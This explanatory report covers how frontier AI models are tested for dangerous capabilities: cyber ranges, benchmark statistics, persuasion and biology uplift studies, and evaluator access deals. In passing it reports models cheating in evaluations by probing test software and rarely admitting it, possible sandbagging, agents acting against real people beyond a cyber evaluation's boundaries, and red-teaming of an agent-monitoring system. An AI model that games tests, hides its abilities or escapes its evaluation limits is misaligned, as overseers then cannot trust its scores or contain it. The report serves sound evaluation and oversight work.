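Faults in the test can push the score down instead. UK AISI warns that software bugs sometimes stop an agent from completing a task it could otherwise solve. In July 2026, the institute found a related fault: it had set up some task prompts wrongly, and agents concluded that a solvable task was impossible within its limits. Testers can catch many of these problems by reading the transcripts, the full records of what a model did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, in which UK AISI staff found refusals and faults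 in tool use.

A score of 60 per cent means little until the testers compare it with a baseline, which can come from people or earlier models. If they use people, they have to decide how skilled the participants should be, how long they get, whether they may use the internet and what they earn for doing well. Participants who are tired and badly paid tend to do worse, which makes the model look better by comparison. If the testers use earlier models, the usual danger is unequal effort. When they spend a week adjusting their methods to the new model but reuse old results for its predecessor, part of the apparent progress comes from their own work. METR thinks human baselines help testers judge how a model would do on entirely new tasks, but expects many of these baselines to stop being useful as models become very good.

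### Reporting the result

UK AISI tries to write much of its report before it has access to the model. Its staff describe the background, the tasks, the scoring method and the kinds of claim they expect to make, and senior researchers and outside advisers review the draft. This saves time when a release is close and makes it harder to choose whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

A developer needs a test report with enough detail to fix a weakness, although UK AISI asks for guarantees that the company will not record the test questions. Officials need to know what the result means for national security. UK AISI has published general trends for the public in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025.

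Even an accurate score can mislead if the report leaves out the test conditions. Readers who do not know that the budget was small will underestimate the model. If they do not know that the safeguards were off, they may think that anyone with an account could get the same help.

### The persuasion study

Two recent studies show how much these choices matter when the test involves people. One, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. It comes from UK AISI and the University of Oxford, with co-authors at Stanford and the London School of Economics. It appeared in June 2026 and has since been revised. The AI replaced the human persuader instead of helping one, so this is not an uplift study.

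In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. They did not know which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference from that group.

The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points. The table shows how the human groups did.

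| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

With only online workers as the baseline, the AI's lead would have been nearly twice its lead over the debaters. To give the expert debaters a fair chance, the researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of preparation, and offered them up to £1,000 in winnings. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their results improved by 1 point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

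The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6) only when the researchers limited its replies to roughly human length and speed. Without that limit, the models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues think the models win by supplying more factual claims, making about 37 per conversation without the limit and 12 with it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart.

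The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective is based on these figures.

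Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

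The study is strong evidence that current models are more persuasive than skilled strangers in short text conversations. It is much weaker evidence about elections, where people hear from many sides and can ignore a message. The participants were paid to have the conversation, a gift of £1 is a small decision, and the study did not test speech, meetings in person, or persuaders whom the audience already trusted. The human persuaders also could not paste in prepared text, which may have held them back in a contest that depended partly on speed.

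### The laboratory trial with novices

The other experiment, an uplift study in biology, was run by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rather than by a safety institute. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which tested whether language models helped beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had one seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

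The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks with a harmless substitute virus. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

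Four of the 77 people with language models managed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

A null result like this one leaves open whether the models made a difference. The interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Here, it runs from a quarter of a novice's chance of success without a model to more than two and a half times that chance. If about one novice in fifteen succeeds with the internet alone, the top of the range would mean that roughly one in six succeeds with a model. With two more successes, the language-model group would have appeared to do better than the internet-only group instead of worse.

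The trial had little statistical power because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. At the rate they saw without models, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The language-model group did better on growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent), though the difference just missed statistical significance, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also used a statistical model to combine all five tasks, and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one.

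On this evidence, the models of mid-2025 probably did not make beginners many times more likely to complete such work, but they could still have provided a smaller, dangerous benefit. The trial also provides little evidence about later models or more skilled users. The participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of the group with access never uploaded an image to the models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On the other hand, the trial provided materials and a laboratory, which real attackers would have to obtain themselves.

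### Why finding nothing is weaker evidence

Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a model can fail for many reasons besides lacking it, including poor prompts, a small token budget, a refusal or a broken tool. UK AISI has a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. No model UK AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a team that stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do it.

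Suppose, for illustration, that experts think a model is equally likely to be able or unable to carry out a certain attack. Their test detects the ability 60 per cent of the time if the model has it, and wrongly reports it 2 per cent of the time if the model does not. A positive result raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50 to 97 per cent, whereas a negative result only lowers it to 29 per cent. A negative result would lower the probability further if the test rarely missed the ability, but testers seldom know how often their tests miss something.

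Models might also downplay their abilities during a test, which UK AISI calls "sandbagging". This would make a negative result unreliable even if the testers had done everything else well. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it.

Testers can make a negative result more convincing by checking that a person can solve the task with the same tools, raising the token budget until the score stops rising, and giving partial credit to see how close the model came. If a model stalled at an early step despite ample computing power and good prompts, it probably lacks the ability. If it was one step from the end when it ran out of tokens, testers should expect the next model to finish, and perhaps the same model with a larger budget.

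A negative result also goes out of date. In December 2025 the UK government reported that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in UK AISI's tests. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations acted against real people and organisations in July 2026. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and on 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It has since tightened controls on agents' internet access. It had allowed that access because real attackers have it, so the safer tests may also give lower scores.

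## Benchmarks: what a score means and how long it lasts

A model that scores 30 per cent on a hard benchmark may be more capable than one that scores 80 per cent on an easy benchmark. Even when two models take the same benchmark, a small difference in their scores may be due to chance. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, because tasks that most models fail in the spring may be easy for all the leading ones by the autumn.

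### Four qualities of a good test

In 2024 evaluators had no agreed standards for tests of general-purpose AI. In the working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed that the European Union set up a group of independent researchers to write and update such standards. They said the standards should promote internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability.

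A test has internal validity if its result is true of the test setting and does not come from a fault in the method. Paskov and colleagues give the example of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, on which scores varied noticeably over ten runs with the same kind of prompt. A developer that ran GPQA only once could unknowingly publish a score that was unusually high by chance.

Cheating damages internal validity too. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes models that searched the internet for solutions or probed the testing software for the answer. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When asked afterwards, the models described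 what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so UK AISI's staff read the transcripts before publishing a result. They know of no successful cheating in their published scores, but they cannot count cheating that nobody noticed.

External validity is how well a result holds outside the test. Meta tested whether Llama 3, a model that anyone can download, would comply with harmful requests. Paskov and colleagues argue that this test was a poor guide to the real risk, because people who download the model can cheaply train away its safeguards. The test may have been accurate for the model as Meta released it, but a criminal could use a modified version.

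A result is reproducible if the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. Outsiders often can't reproduce UK AISI's hacking tests. It tested OpenAI's newest models without their cyber safeguards, so a university that tried the same tasks on the public versions would probably get refusals and a much lower score. Cost is another obstacle. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a single run of a frontier model on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829. Few academic groups could afford ten such runs for every new model.

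A test is portable if other organisations can run it on their own equipment without much extra engineering. UK AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, does not seem very portable. The institute switched off a Windows security feature because it worked badly on the virtual machines that host the network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). An institute with different equipment might be able to leave the feature on, but it would then be running a different test.

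Getting all four qualities at once is hard. A list of questions is easy to copy and rerun, especially with free software such as Inspect, but answering questions is not much like attacking a company. A realistic network is a better guide to what an attacker could do, but it is expensive to build and hard to move. For the severe risks that safety institutes study, external validity probably deserves the most weight, as long as someone other than the builders can still check the test.

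### What a percentage measures

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 chemistry questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80 per cent. But most people want to know how well it would answer other questions of the same kind, and the 200 questions are only a sample of these. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 74.5 to 85.5 per cent.

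NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the test's own questions, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. It explains that evaluators often publish one percentage without saying which they mean. A model that reliably answers 166 of 200 chemistry questions is better on that benchmark than a model with a slightly lower score, but it may not be better at chemistry. A company choosing between the two would have little reason to pay extra for the higher-scoring model.

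An average can also hide how consistent a model is. NIST compared word problems about tables of data with problems in formal logic. A set of models scored about 83 per cent on each group. The models answered each table problem more consistently, but did well on some and badly on others. On the logic problems, they were more likely to answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer will therefore tend to improve accuracy more on logic problems than on table problems.

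NIST's preferred method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It usually gives narrower uncertainty ranges but depends on more assumptions about the data. When NIST applied it to 22 models, the question writers' difficulty labels for GPQA were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. This is a reason for caution with any benchmark that sorts its tasks into levels such as "apprentice" and "expert", because a model that passes the expert tasks may not be able to do everything an expert can.

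### The first cyber range

UK AISI first adapted public hacking challenges, but these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025). A typical challenge also tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine many. The institute therefore started to build its own cyber ranges.

The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

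UK AISI also counts how many steps a model completes before it stops. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If the institute had counted only completed attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that could not complete the first step.

The range is easier than a real network in some important ways, because it has no security staff and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but that the test could not show whether the model would succeed against good defences.

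Mythos Preview scored zero on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office systems that come before the industrial ones, so the score was almost no evidence about its ability to attack that equipment. UK AISI could tell only because it looked at where the attempts ended.

### Three successes in ten, and six

The institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The two versions' counts alone do not establish that the model had improved at the attack.

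Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check such small numbers. The two versions had 9 successes in 20 runs between them. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would decide how the 9 successes fell between the two sets of 10 runs. The probability that the older version gets exactly *k* of them is

C(10, *k*) × C(10, 9 − *k*) ÷ C(20, 9),

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 of the 20 runs succeed. In 62,120 of these, the split is at least as uneven as 3 to 6, in one direction or the other. Dividing the second number by the first gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37. Two equally good versions would therefore produce a gap this large more than a third of the time, while researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they claim a difference.

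With only 10 runs each, the newer version would have needed 9 successes to pass that threshold. The table shows what would happen if UK AISI did more runs and the success rates stayed at 30 and 60 per cent.

| Runs of each version | Successes | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 and 6 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 6 and 12 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 9 and 18 | 0.037 |

Thirty runs of each version would be enough only if the rates happened to stay that far apart. If the true rates are 30 and 60 per cent, an institute that wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would need between 42 and 49 runs of each version, depending on the method of calculation. A run with 100 million tokens cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so 49 runs of each of two versions would cost about $8,300. A national institute could afford that, but doing it for every model and every range shortly before a release would be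 much harder.

The newer version could still easily be much better than the older one, because three successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Other evidence also suggests a large improvement. The newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also describes an earlier version of Mythos Preview as very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and the April version as much better than GPT-5.5 at one important part of it.

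Running every task the same number of times wastes money on tasks where the result is already clear. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces free software that stops repeating a task once the estimate of the model's success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57 and 97 per cent. A team that had planned few runs would save less. The software also requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, because a single success at something dangerous may be what the testers most need to know about.

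### When the best models reach the top

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 per cent of the time.

Saturation also affects UK AISI's estimates of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the time horizon for hacking at 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. But the institute's test set contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newer version of Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so nobody can tell from these tasks how quickly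 it would start to fail on longer ones.

UK AISI partly avoids this problem by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. But the limit leads the institute to understate what models can do, as any small token budget would.

Saturation can also make unequal models look alike. Epoch AI reports that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum scores, which hid a large gap between the two. The gap became visible when researchers released harder benchmarks.

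### Zero Energy

UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route to the goal. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

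The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. On 1 December it reported that two OpenAI models had, and that the range was solved the first time anyone used it.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

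Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, gives a shorter time than those in the table because it is based on the fastest run, which lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long.

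Small samples are much less of a problem here than with the two versions of Mythos Preview. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only two attempts, the p-value for its difference from GPT-6.2 Astra would be about 0.01. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, but even that rate would be alarming.

Both Astra models got full marks on Zero Energy, so it was saturated for them from the start. Their results differ only in time and cost, and time depends partly on how fast the developer's computers run.

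Success was easier in this test than it would be against a well-run company. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small and had automated protection, but no security team, cloud services or real users. Its systems lacked the latest security updates, and the Windows feature that was off would have helped protect passwords. Most importantly, UK AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. The institute plans to fix the router and to test starting positions both inside and outside the network.

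Other conditions probably held the models back. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results. UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted by The Jakarta Post. This seems right for an attacker already inside a network. It is less certain for an attacker outside, because the router error removed part of the work that attacker would have to do.

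Peter Haigh of the NCSC also warned, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

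CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the institute kept raising its forecasts throughout 2026 and progress still exceeded them. If a range takes five months to build and lasts for one round of tests, building a new one each time won't keep up. It may be better to reuse a range and make it harder in stages, for example by adding security staff or software that responds to the attack. UK AISI has been planning tests with active defences since April.

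### Publishing the questions or withholding them

A benchmark can also lose its value through contamination, when the test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Paskov and colleagues point out that this becomes more likely as a benchmark ages. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent contamination, but it also prevents other people from checking them.

Open question sets are the easiest to check. Because GPQA is public, NIST could estimate the difficulty of each question and look for faulty ones, and anyone who doubts the analysis can repeat it. But copies of the questions spread across the internet, where developers collect training data. A developer can try to filter them out, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that the filter worked. A model that can use the internet during the test may also find the solutions there.

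In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that keeps the questions secret but publishes the scores. Contributors submit a dataset that nobody else can obtain, along with a task to perform on it. Developers can submit their models, and NIST runs every model on the same withheld data with the same scoring, then publishes the results with a measure of their uncertainty. NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party, so that developers do not have to trust one another with the questions.

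AITE began with only three tests and results from one model, though NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. The first three involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST (2026). They have little to do with the dangerous abilities that safety institutes look for, so AITE is relevant here mainly for its method. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns that nobody should expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks.

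Withheld data can still lose some of their value. If a developer submits twenty slightly different versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, it has partly fitted the model to the hidden test without seeing a question. NIST could reduce this risk by limiting submissions or replacing the data from time to time.

Governments do not publish the questions in their secret tests, such as the American classified benchmark, and usually do not publish the scores. The US administration also did not disclose the details of its testing agreements with developers, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models* (2026). There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it can hide mistakes. UK AISI missed the router error in Zero Energy during its own review, and outsiders know about the error only because the institute chose to publish it.

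| | Open question sets | NIST's AITE | Secret government tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the questions | Everyone | NIST and the data provider | Government testers |
| Who sees the scores | Everyone, if the tester publishes | Everyone | Officials and usually the developer |
| Who can find errors in the test | Anyone | NIST and the data provider | Government testers |
| Main danger | Contamination | Fitting a model to repeated scores | Mistakes that nobody outside can find |

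Withholding the test data and publishing the scores seems the best default for comparing ordinary abilities, because the public gets the results and the questions stay useful longer. Secrecy is hard to avoid in tests of weapons knowledge, but testers could still let a few trusted outsiders inspect the work. Paskov and colleagues recommend this kind of "secure release" of data and code for tests where reproducibility would improve risk assessment. They also want testers to document their methods and computing setup, which an institute can often do without revealing any questions.

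### How far open-weight models trail

Testers can also use benchmarks to estimate how long only a few companies will control a dangerous ability. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, or weights, so its developer cannot monitor users, withdraw the model or prevent people from removing its safeguards. Companies can therefore use the time between a closed model's release and the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model to improve their defences.

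UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The institute gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then found the closed model with the most similar performance and counted the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of 4 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 5 months earlier.

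The 7-month figure comes from a different test, The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got only about as far on it as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released slightly less than 7 months earlier. The range of "4 to 7 months" therefore combines a smaller gap on short tasks with a larger one on long attacks, and is not a margin of error around a single measurement. The estimate also understates how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro is. That model did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from 7 months earlier that was not among the best models at hacking even then.

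UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. The short tasks are also limited, since only 8 of the 70 are at expert level, where the danger is greatest. The institute made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best, so it may have slightly overestimated the gap.

The method supports the conclusion that the best open models of mid-2026 could do roughly what the best closed models did last winter, at least on short hacking tasks. It supports no conclusion about biology or persuasion, and it cannot predict whether the gap will stay the same. The comparison came too early to show how long open models would need to match the large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

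Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, soon provided a partial test. Britain and the United States evaluated it together, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and Moonshot later released its weights. Mythos Preview had first completed the same range about three months earlier. With 10 runs each, Kimi K3's 1 success is statistically indistinguishable from Mythos Preview's 3 (p is about 0.58), so this result on its own would suggest a very short gap.

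A second benchmark suggested a much longer lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models achieved a full exploit, meaning complete use of a software flaw, in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none. An open model can therefore be a few months behind at one kind of hacking and further behind at another.

By December the NCSC was citing UK AISI for a gap of four to six months. It expected open models to match the hacking ability of the Astra models during 2027. This forecast assumes that open models will catch up with a sudden jump about as fast as they caught up with steadier progress. Kimi K3's results leave that in doubt, but a company that has to replace old systems would be unwise to count on having more time.

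## Access to models: agreements, refusals and rival governments

Anyone can test an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 without permission, but outsiders can test a closed model only as far as its developer allows. The leading closed models are American, and since the summer of 2026 the US government has also influenced who gets them first.

### Degrees of access

There are five main degrees of access, and each lets a tester answer different questions.

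| Degree of access | What the tester gets | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product that any customer uses | How do the model and its safeguards behave for ordinary users? |
| Early version | A copy of the model before release | Should the developer fix something before launch? |
| Version without safeguards | A model that does not refuse, with its filters off | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? |
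| Internal documents | Risk reports, training records, answers to written questions | Does the evidence support the company's claims about safety? |
| Staff placed inside the company | A desk, internal systems and conversations with employees | How does the company train, use and monitor models that the public has not seen? |

Testers can use the public interface to find out whether a chatbot gives reckless medical advice, or how long its filters withstand an attacker. It is a poor way to measure dangerous abilities, because refusals interfere with the tests and the results come too late to influence the release.

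Giving testers an early version of a model solves the timing problem. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates.

METR (2026) reports that for its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the final checkpoint, the model's raw chain of thought, and a "railfree" version without safeguards. The chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, can help a tester tell whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or misunderstood the instructions.

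Model versions without safeguards are risky to share. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations at two external testing partners. Developers therefore have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to be careful about who gets these versions.

Evaluators can learn things from internal documents that they can't learn by testing the finished model, such as what the developer already knows about a fault. METR received OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire about risk. According to its updates page, METR also published reviews in October and November of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment and one on automated research. But the company writes these documents, and a reader may not notice what it has left out.

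People inside the company can compare the documents with the original records and test systems that outsiders never see. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities that they could not have found through a public interface.

Deeper access can reduce a tester's freedom to publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI had anything removed.

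### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would accept "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence".

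The negotiations were harder. Reuters's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

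Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

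Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.

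Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank cannot choose a different one, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

Anthropic also chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture's joint group with Anthropic seems hard to reconcile with that rule.

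OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. Checking the first and third claims requires access to training records and internal systems.

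Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The published terms support this criticism, because they give evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. An employee, by contrast, can look around and come across something unexpected.

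Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now be more guarded.

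None of the embedded evaluators named so far is a government safety institute. Leading developers may soon bring in more private evaluators under the accord they signed at the White House in September. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have independent board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

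### The agreements with governments

In 2024 the American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements provided for access to "major new models" before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That wording does not specify which models are major or how early access begins. The service, which advises Congress, also noted that the agreements did not require the government to tell the public about the tests, and that some frontier developers had not signed such agreements.

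The institute, by then renamed CAISI, extended the arrangement to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that these agreements allow testing before and after release. Experts from several government agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models with reduced safeguards or none.

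The May agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the government and the companies had renegotiated to fit the priorities of the Commerce Secretary and the White House. So the government can change the terms, as the companies can.

UK AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The agreements provide for access before deployment, and Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, has called them "long-standing arrangements". The institute has received versions of models without safeguards, which its Zero Energy tests required. In September, however, it discovered that it could not count on getting every model.

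### Executive Order 14409

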